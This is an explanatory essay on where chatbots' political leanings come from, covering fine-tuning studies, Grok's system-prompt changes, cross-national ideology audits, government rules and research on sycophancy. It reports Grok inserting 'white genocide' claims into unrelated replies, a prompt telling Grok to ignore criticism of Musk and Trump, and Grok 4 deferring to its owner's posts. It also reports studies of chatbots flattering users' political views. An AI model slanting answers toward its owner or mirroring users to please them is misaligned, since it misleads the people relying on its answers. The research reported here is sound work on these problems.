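*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) was an early demonstration of how little training it takes to change a model's politics. It produced three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could train further on their own examples.

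| Version | Some of the sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

LeftWingGPT's extra training text amounted to roughly sixty books, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). On political orientation tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre.

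The tests probably exaggerate the change. Rozado also had GPT-3.5 Turbo write slanted answers to political questions and added these to the training data, so the models had been trained on material much like the tests. A model that has learned to choose right-wing answers on a test may still give an ordinary answer about a bakery. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) conceded that making a model choose from fixed answers does not resemble normal use. That study also examined other kinds of output, including the policy recommendations that models write, and most ordinary chatbots still leaned left. Researchers have since trained much smaller models towards chosen ideologies, including one small enough to run on a phone, so a company doesn't need a lot of money to do this.

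### What xAI changed in Grok

xAI has changed a chatbot's politics in public, and mostly through the system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok started to bring up violence against white South Africans in replies about other subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). It told another user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", SpaceDaily reported.

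Chatbots can invent explanations of their own behaviour, but xAI largely confirmed Grok's. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called this a violation of its policies. It promised to publish its prompts, as IT-Online reported, and to review changes more strictly.

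Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of openly pushing for the genocide of white people. His interest in the subject suggests he may have been involved, but it does not show that he ordered the change. The incident is better evidence of what one person with access to the prompt can do than of what the company wanted.

Musk says that Grok should be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", but he has also publicly objected to particular answers and promised to change them. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his, according to WUSF (2025). In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, and Musk accused it of "parroting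 legacy media". By early July its instructions were to assume that some information in the media was biased, Fortune (2025) found.

The New York Times measured the effect of such changes, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This came close to isolating the effect of the prompts. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the prompt from May. With the prompt from 6 July, which told it to be politically incorrect, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

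By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Musk is very unlikely to have wanted that shift to the left. xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version's answers were much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So the slant on X came largely from a few sentences that xAI's employees wrote.

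### Whether other chatbots resemble their makers

Few chatbot companies have an owner who publicly disputes the chatbot's answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for a more general pattern in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East.

The researchers asked each model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about US surveillance. They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They chose this method over asking the models for opinions because answers to questionnaires vary with the wording. They repeated it for 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in whichever of the six official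 languages of the United Nations the model supported. Each figure had tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. The researchers averaged the scores for each of the 61 tags to get an ideological profile of each model in each language.

These profiles differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end than answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Models made in the West also gave more favourable answers about figures who stood for equality, minority groups and human rights, while models made in Russia gave more favourable answers about those who stood for nationalisation, traditional morality and Russia.

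The contrast was sharper when models wrote in the language of the country where they were built. American models writing in English reviewed Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

The first version of Buyl and colleagues' study, from October 2024, covered 17 models and 4,339 figures in English and Chinese only. Of the 15 models that answered in both languages, 14 shifted in the same direction when they switched to Chinese. But Western and non-Western models differed even when both answered in English, so language alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

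The results within countries fit the theory less well. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most progressive and Grok 1.5, an early version, was at the other end, as most people would expect. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, which hardly anyone would have guessed from the companies' reputations. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba wants to do well in international rankings while Baidu builds for customers at home, which would mean the difference has more to do with markets than with anybody's beliefs.

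The researchers did not try to identify causes. Chinese and American models differ in their training text, their raters and the laws their makers obey, so the effects of each are hard to separate. The German project behind one model, Teuken, set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and Teuken's French and Spanish answers were clear outliers at the progressive end. The developers of Silma, a Saudi model, built it on Gemma, an open model from Google. Silma was near the conservative end, far from Google's Gemini, so its later training may have moved it a long way.

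Another problem is that each model graded its own descriptions, so two models might write equally warm accounts of Snowden but score them differently. Using one outside grader for all the descriptions would have removed this doubt.

The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports co-author Tijl De Bie's view that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people will use these models.

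A much smaller comparison gave a different result for Russia. Chayka and Sukhov (2023), in *Comparing Chatbots Trained In Different Languages*, put ten questions to ChatGPT-3 and RuGPT-3, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank. The questions included who blew up the Nord Stream pipeline and whether NATO is involved in the war in Ukraine. An answer scored 1 if it matched the position of the model's home government, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if it was neutral.

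| | In Russian | In English |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3, against the US government's positions | 8 | 8 |
| RuGPT-3, against the Russian government's positions | −2 | −3 |

RuGPT-3 therefore contradicted the Russian government more often than it agreed with it. Chayka and Sukhov still conclude that AI systems have a pronounced ideology, and they expect Russian models to become more ideological as the country's technology develops. The Russian models that Buyl and colleagues tested a year later fit that prediction, but both the models and the test were different. The RuGPT-3 test also had only ten questions, and one of them, about where inflation is highest, has a factual answer. If the result is right, though, a national champion can build a model that does not share its government's opinions. For the model to share them, somebody has to train or instruct it to do so.

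### What governments require

China's government has written detailed instructions for this. Its Interim Measures of 2023 regulate AI services that generate content for the public in China, and a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out what companies should check. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard covers almost every stage at which a company can steer a model:

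- Before collecting text from a source, the company must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collecting the text.
- People who label or rate data must pass an assessment that includes the relevant laws.
- At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks.
- The chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others.

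Some of the 31 risks, such as discrimination, would be familiar anywhere. But a draft companion standard on training data, translated by CSET, lists violations of the "Socialist Core Values" first among its risks. According to CSET, the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard included guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. Since chatbots must answer every question outside the forbidden categories, a Chinese company can't have its model refuse to discuss politics at all and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

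Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the standard, so in China the makers also help to write the state's rules. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, but it attributes this to labels for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, so it is weak evidence about political answers.

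The US government has used its power as a customer to influence language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the order mainly targeted diversity, equity and inclusion. The Office of Management and Budget turned it into purchasing rules that December. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the rules use the word "woke" only when citing the order's title, and describes them as otherwise reading like rules for high-risk contracts.

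OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for agencies to require compliance in their contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report violations. The rules don't ban any particular model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that vendors must tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a model. National security systems and models under free, open-source licences are exempt. Hickok (2026) criticises the rules for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

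The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the principles on to its contracting officers in May. The rules remain in force in late 2026 and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

Unlike the Chinese standard, the American rules don't cover what a company offers the public. They may still affect public chatbots, because a company might prefer to train one model that satisfies federal buyers instead of maintaining two. Buyl and colleagues warn that any legal demand for neutrality could be abused politically, because the concept is so poorly defined. A government can call an answer biased because it dislikes it, and a vendor has a reason to agree if it wants to keep a large contract.

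### Owners' commercial interests

A company's commercial interests may also differ from its owner's politics. xAI offers a combative Grok to the public on X and a more neutral one to businesses. This makes commercial sense if each audience prefers the version it gets, regardless of Musk's politics.

A chatbot can serve its owner most directly through what it tells people about the owner. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change, an explanation it gave again in May. An instruction like this is hard to detect from the answers alone, because a reply about Musk's honesty might have contained only true sentences and still left out the main criticisms.

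Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should assess Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as anyone else's, and it should help with a critical news story about Anthropic if it would help with one about another company. But it should also weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic. These rules are compatible in principle, but an outsider who gets a cautious answer about Anthropic can't easily tell which rule produced it.

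OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and says that they appear separately from the answers and don't influence them. Even if that is so, selling advertising gives a company another reason to tolerate sycophancy, because it earns more when people chat for longer.

This evidence tells us more about motive than about how chatbots behave. Researchers could test the behavior directly by giving a chatbot the same customer complaint many times, sometimes about its own maker and sometimes about a rival, and comparing the advice. The complaint would have to be fictional because the companies' real products may differ in quality.

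### Leanings that nobody chose

Makers can change a chatbot's politics, but that doesn't mean they chose the politics it has. In the same study as the fine-tuning, Rozado gave 24 chatbots each of 11 political tests ten times. Most tests put most of the chatbots left of centre, though the Nolan Test classed most of them as moderate. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. The chatbots came from many companies and included Alibaba's Qwen and an early Grok. If each one spoke for its owner, their results should have differed more.

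Rozado warns that this does not prove companies put their politics into chatbots on purpose. The leaning might come from the instructions given to raters or from cultural norms that nobody thinks of as political. Some models may also have picked up ChatGPT's leanings, along with its style, from being trained on text it wrote, although Rozado doubts that this explains every case.

Pretraining is another possible source of chatbots' political leanings, but the evidence on it is poor. Five models that had only been through pretraining scored close to the centre. This doesn't rule pretraining out, because 42 percent of their responses were unusable and random answers would also score close to the centre.

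Attempts to correct a chatbot's political leaning can have unintended effects, as when a third of Grok's answers moved left and when it praised Hitler in July 2025. Users also noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* attributes this to training or hidden instructions. xAI said that when a user asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. If this explanation is right, Grok 4 deferred to its owner without being told to. xAI then changed the system prompt to stop this.

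The usual reply is that a company also makes a choice when it has measured its chatbot's slant, knows how to change it and releases the chatbot anyway. Companies can't claim to be powerless, since a few sentences in a prompt can change many answers. They also can't avoid the choice by aiming for the centre, because, as De Bie told Dolan, neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

This is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't explain where the leaning came from. A company is answerable for a leaning it never corrects, but the leaning isn't evidence of the company's own views. To trace a stance to its source, researchers would need to put the same questions to one model after pretraining, after each later round of training, and with and without its system prompt. The New York Times could make the last comparison for Grok because xAI had published its prompts. Outsiders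 can compare the training stages only if companies release the intermediate versions.

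## The view that chatbots only reflect the person asking

Some researchers doubt that chatbots have stances of their own. They think a chatbot produces whatever fits the person asking and the wording of the prompt. If they are right, there is no stance to trace back through the stages of training.

### Playing a part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. In their account, a model that has only been pretrained just continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer puts a kind of script before the conversation, containing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever that assistant would say next. The user's messages become part of the script and can change the character. If they read like a story about a rogue AI, the most likely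 next line is one that a rogue AI would say.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object might choose a teapot and stick to it, but a chatbot chooses nothing and only has to make each yes or no fit its earlier answers. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits. If the player then asks it to generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They think a chatbot's character is likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on. They describe it as "role-play all the way down", with no real self underneath.

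On this account, a chatbot has no settled view of the four-day week to discover, just as there was no settled object before the game ended. But Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before post-training, which companies use to fix one character firmly. Companies also write the instructions that come before the user's first message. So the account explains how a chatbot could take its stance from the user, but the stance could also come from the company.

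### From role-play to agreement

A chatbot can play a character who disagrees with the user, such as a debating opponent. The idea that chatbots mostly play agreeable characters comes from research on sycophancy.

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, tested five models that are now old. A linguist turned tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion into 333 plain statements of opinion, and annotators marked whether each model's reply agreed with the statement. On average, the models agreed three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio was 6.2 for an early Llama model from Meta and 1.6 for ChatGPT, which often replied that it had no opinion.

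Nehring and colleagues attribute chatbots' tendency to agree with users to pretraining. In most texts, a sentence is much more likely to agree with the one before it than to contradict it, so a model that continues text will tend to agree as well. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes a second cause in post-training, where the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. A company can remove this cause more easily, because it can change how it collects and weighs the ratings.

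More recent experiments vary who appears to be asking and measure how much the answer changes. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that strongly divide Democrats and Republicans. In some versions, a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" came before the question. They then checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers in real surveys.

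| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence about the user moved every model's answers from the Democrats' side to the Republicans'. Describing the user as a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, and Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already respond to an unidentified user as if that person were similar. When they asked the models which answer this user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the user, the models nearly always mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Part of the leftward lean that Rozado and others measured may therefore come from models agreeing with the kind of person they assume is asking.

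A simpler reading is that the models took "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models with firm commitments should have resisted, whereas the models that started furthest left moved the most to the right. But six actors playing the same Republican role would show this pattern too, because those who started further left would have further to move.

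The models still leaned left when they had no left-wing user to agree with, so an assumption that the asker is a professor can't explain the whole lean either. In a smaller test with the 30 most partisan questions, answers to an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved right by less than a tenth as much as answers to the conservative Republican did.

### Wording that gives the user away

Users often reveal their politics through their choice of words, without stating them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change in wording moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs for open models, whose weights anyone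 can download, and in 4.2 percent for three closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Most of these reversals happened in multiple-choice answers. When the closed models wrote freely, as they do for ordinary users, they changed sides in only 1.2 percent of pairs. Their answers still moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by 0.25 to 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The shift is too consistent to be noise, but far too small to suggest that the models have no position except the one in the question.

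Adding an assumption to the question, such as that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow, usually had a larger effect. This is weaker evidence of mirroring, because both assumptions can be true and a model can accept each in turn without contradicting itself.

Chatbots seem to yield more to users in longer exchanges. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. However, the simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over, which few real users set out to do.

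Bisbee and colleagues therefore also looked for the effect in WildChat, the collection of real conversations in which Qiu and colleagues had looked for a loss of diversity. They searched for 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", and left out conversations where the user had asked for a particular point of view. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording separately, from −1 for all liberal terms to +1 for all conservative ones. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average, and comparing only conversations on the same topic gave nearly the same figure. Real users do get some of their own vocabulary back, but not necessarily their opinions, since a chatbot may write "voter fraud" to explain that it is rare.

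### A reflection of whom?

An answer that depends on the user may still not reflect what the user thinks. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated two things that a chatbot might respond to: a description of the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", and an opinion in the user's own voice. AI judges rated the answers of 13 models on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

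The models that moved most in response to the user's group tended to move least in response to the user's opinion. Answers from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, differed by nearly 16 points between left-wing and right-wing groups. When opinions came without a group, Kimi moved against them by about 5 points on the same measure. When a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, its answer moved 6.9 points to the right. Opinions moved Llama 3.3 much more than groups did. A conservative who wants Fridays off might therefore hear arguments against the idea from one chatbot and arguments for it from another.

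The set-up partly explains the size of these swings, because the prompt told each model that it was writing an analysis for a user with this background, which encourages the model to tailor its answer. The judges also agreed with each other less when a prompt contained both a group and an opinion. But Kimi, at least, was largely reflecting a stereotype rather than the person asking.

### ChatGPT before the midterms

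Apart from those in WildChat, the users in these experiments were fictional, and most revealed their politics just before asking their questions. Real users have months of chats about recipes and spreadsheets that may hardly mention politics. Princeton researchers tested how ChatGPT responds to such a history, and the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports their first results.

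Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first answered questions about their party, ideology and voting intentions, and the researchers did not share these answers with ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions through their own accounts. These covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

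The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information about which answers had drawn on memory.

The comparison needs a second answer without memory because ChatGPT answers the same question differently each time. Suppose a Republican in Ohio asks about tariffs and gets an answer rated 1 with memory on and 0 with it off. The difference may come from memory or from the ordinary variation between any two answers. If two answers without memory also tend to differ by a point, memory has added nothing. In the audit, an answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without it did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale.

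This figure shows that memory changed the slant, but not in which direction. The researchers therefore also measured movement towards each participant's own party, which averaged 0.10 standard deviations. This is the better evidence of mirroring, because random variation would not tend to favour the user's party, but it is statistically weaker than the first result (*p* below 0.05, compared with below 0.001).

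The effect is small. If the slant of the answers follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations moves an answer from the middle to the 54th percentile. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory widens the gap between the answers a Democrat and a Republican receive by about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point on the judges' scale.

The judges also found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. A user would struggle to notice this difference in emphasis without seeing somebody else's answers.

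The true effect of the user could be larger than 0.10. Everybody sent the same questions, so the audit excludes any effect of people's own wording. Turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous either, because the model often still has access to their name and rough location, and any slant these cause would appear in both sets of answers. On the other hand, a result this close to zero could easily shrink, since the analysis is preliminary and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine the method and the data.

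### Subjects on which chatbots don't give way

A chatbot with no stance should agree with its users equally readily on every subject. Timoneda tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, the user mentioned an opinion during small talk, asked a question on the same subject and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

When the subject was pineapple on pizza, every system moved towards the user's taste. When it was Nazism or climate change, five of the six held firm whoever was asking, while Grok made the most concessions to climate sceptics. On abortion they went separate ways:

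- GPT-5.5 answered and moved towards each user's view.
- Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and with almost nobody else, but did not move towards their view.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

The pizza conversations show that all six systems can pick up a user's preference and go along with it. When they don't do so on other subjects, something must be preventing it, and Timoneda attributes this to choices the companies made in training or afterwards. Grok's treatment of abortion is especially hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots only reflect the person asking, because a chatbot that did so would reflect liberals as well as conservatives.

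### Reading values inside a model

A chatbot that answers firmly might only be following a rule about what to say on delicate subjects. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues at Delft University of Technology looked inside three open models for something more general. They staged ten-turn conversations in which another model played the user. Each of their ten scenarios set two respectable values against each other.

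Five scenarios set *self-direction*, or choosing for oneself, against *security*. In one, the user is wondering whether to leave a stable job for a less predictable one with more freedom. The other five set *universalism*, which is concern for everybody's welfare, against *power*, which covers control, status and advantage. In one of these, the user is deciding whether to spend a limited budget on their own department or on something that benefits the whole organisation.

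The researchers measured values with a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which change with every word, unlike the weights. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a score by multiplying each number by a constant and adding up the results:

score = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, and the c's and b are constants that a program adjusts until the scores match a set of labelled examples. Liscio and colleagues used about 67,000 texts labelled for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, and fitted one such formula, or probe, for each value. After every turn, they ran the whole conversation through the model again and applied the probes to the activations at the end.

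To compare two values, they converted each value's score into standard deviations above or below its average in the labelled texts. The *alignment score* is the difference between the two. If universalism is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and power is 0.5 above, the alignment score is 1.0, which means a lean towards universalism. A negative score would mean a lean towards power.

Without pressure from the user, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and towards self-direction over security. They came to favour power over universalism when a user kept arguing for power, but they still favoured self-direction, though less strongly, when a user kept arguing for security. This difference may be entirely because the lean towards self-direction was stronger to begin with.

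The researchers then steered the model towards one value, either with written instructions or by changing its activations directly, while the user argued for the other. They tested 48 combinations of model, method, pair of values and direction. In 39 of them, the average score stayed on the side the model had favoured at the start. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was on that side.

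This count overstates how strongly the models kept to their initial leans. If the steering and the user's influence cancelled out exactly, even a slight initial lean would win all 48 times. Some of the wins also came mostly from the first reply. In one condition, Qwen's lean towards self-direction fell from 2.1 on the first turn to 0.4 or less on the second. In four of the 48 combinations, changing the activations damaged the text so badly that it scored below 50 out of 100 for coherence.

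Better evidence comes from conversations in which both the instructions and the user favoured power. The smaller of two Llama models moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it was leaning towards universalism again. Nobody in the conversation was arguing for universalism, so the model can't have been reflecting anyone.

The probe is imprecise. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it scores the right one higher about 83 percent of the time. For power, this falls to 73 percent with Qwen and 77 percent with the smaller Llama, so the probe is less accurate on the lean that users managed to reverse. The researchers did not check its readings against human judgment. Because it reads the model's activations after the whole conversation, it may pick up values from the user's messages as well as the model's replies. The three models are also older and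 smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may be harder or easier to sway.

### What is left of the view

The claim that chatbots have no stance of their own is false for the models in these experiments. They lean one way even when the user expresses no view, and on some subjects they keep their position under pressure. A defender of the role-playing account could reply that the lean belongs to the assistant character and not to the model. That may well be right, but the character appears in millions of conversations with people who did not write it. Its stance has to come from the training text, the raters or the company's instructions, and so from choices the chatbot's makers made.

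The weaker claim that users move a chatbot's answers away from a starting point still holds, but how far depends heavily on the circumstances. A user who declares a party and makes the model choose between fixed options can move its answers from one side of the political centre to the other, whereas months of chat history barely changed what ChatGPT told voters in Ohio.

Whether a chatbot reflects the person asking also depends on the company that makes it. Timoneda found that, on abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A company can therefore change which users its chatbot agrees with, and the users it stops agreeing with have no easy way to find out.

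## Whether feedback from some users changes what a model tells others

Training on user feedback may only make a model more agreeable, or it may shift the model's answers for everyone towards the views of the users who rate them. Törnberg and colleagues think such a shift could set off a *centrifugal alignment spiral*. Conservatives would choose one chatbot and liberals another, and each company would train its model on its own users' feedback. The models' answers would then diverge, giving people more reason to choose the chatbot on their side. The spiral would leave two populations, each with its own chatbot, rather than the single dominant belief that the lock-in hypothesis predicts.

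The spiral can happen only if people's politics affect which chatbot they choose, feedback from a one-sided audience changes the chatbot's answers to questions that nobody rated, and users notice the difference and choose accordingly. There is evidence for the first two conditions.

### Republicans on Grok, Democrats on Claude

The evidence on how people choose an AI system comes mainly from a companion experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. The 1,884 American participants evaluated the output of four AI systems and later selected one for a task that paid them for accurate answers. They saw either the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and either political or general-knowledge questions first.

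Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later one, when participants earned money for accuracy. Perhaps politics still affected their choices because they sincerely thought the chatbot on their side was more accurate.

In 71 percent of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking at random among four. The simulation settings that Törnberg and colleagues derived from the experiment imply return rates of about 77 percent with brand names and 65 percent without, so brand loyalty explains only part of this tendency. Some participants may have gone back to the model that gave better answers.

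*@Grok Is This True?* also found a partisan split in public use. It examined 1,671,841 requests on X, between February and September 2025, for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a fact. Requests to Grok came much more from Republicans than from Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But people who call a bot into a public argument may pick the one they expect to take their side, and may care less which one they use for other tasks, such as finding a recipe.

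Even with these gaps, a chatbot's audience would include many people from both parties. Suppose the parties are the same size, a quarter of people choose a particular chatbot, and the share who choose it is 10.3 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. About 30 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats then choose it, so its audience is 60 percent Republican. A gap of 19.9 points would make it 70 percent. Törnberg and colleagues trained their models on audiences that were 90 percent one party, which they describe as a stress test.

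### From a preference to a change in the weights

The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, with the answers broken down by party. Training used the 500 available questions on which the parties differed most. The model wrote eight responses to each question, each of which had to select one of the survey's options. Fifty synthetic users, each an entry in a computer program with an assigned party, then compared the responses.

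Suppose one question is whether the law should limit the working week to four days, and that 65 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans are in favour. Some of the eight responses select "favour" and the rest select "oppose". A synthetic Democrat always prefers the option that was more popular among Democrats, which produces this pair:

- Preferred response: "Selected option: Favour"
- Rejected response: "Selected option: Oppose"

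A synthetic Republican produces the same pair the other way round, because most Republicans are opposed.

The researchers trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For each pair it calculates

score = β × [ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model currently gives to the preferred and the rejected response, q₁ and q₂ are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same two responses, and β is a constant, which was 0.1 in this study. If the frozen copy gives each response 40 percent, and the model has moved to 50 percent for "favour" and 30 percent for "oppose", the score is

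0.1 × [ln(0.5/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.4)] = 0.1 × [0.223 + 0.288] = 0.051

The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into a predicted chance that a user prefers "favour". At the start of training the score is 0, so the prediction is 50 percent. It is now 51.3 percent. Training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to how often users actually prefer that response.

With a 90 percent Democratic audience, about 45 of the 50 pairs push the model towards "favour" and about five push it back. For the prediction to reach 90 percent, the odds of "favour" over "oppose" would have to grow about three-billion-fold. No ordinary training run produces a change nearly that large, so the size of the change depends heavily on how strongly and how long the company trains the model.

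Synthetic users from the same party also agree with each other far more than real ones do, because each of them votes with the party's majority. In the four-day week example, 63 percent of a real audience that was 90 percent Democrats would be in favour, compared with 47 percent of one that was 90 percent Republicans. In the experiment, the figures are 90 and 10 percent.

### What the two copies answered

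Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three open models, one on feedback from the mostly Democratic audience and the other on feedback from the mostly Republican one. They then asked both copies 160 questions that were not used in training, without describing the user. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
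|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Some of these differences are probably accidental, since two copies trained on the same feedback might also disagree now and then. The researchers did not train such a pair for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence. The researchers gave every answer a *political margin*, the share of Democrats who chose it in the survey minus the share of Republicans. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience had the higher average margin. For any one model, this would happen by chance in all five of its runs one time in 32.

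The political shift was small compared with the number of answers that changed. The rates of change that Törnberg and colleagues report imply that the two copies' average margins differed by only 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Many of the changes must have been between options about equally popular with both parties, or in the opposite direction from the one expected.

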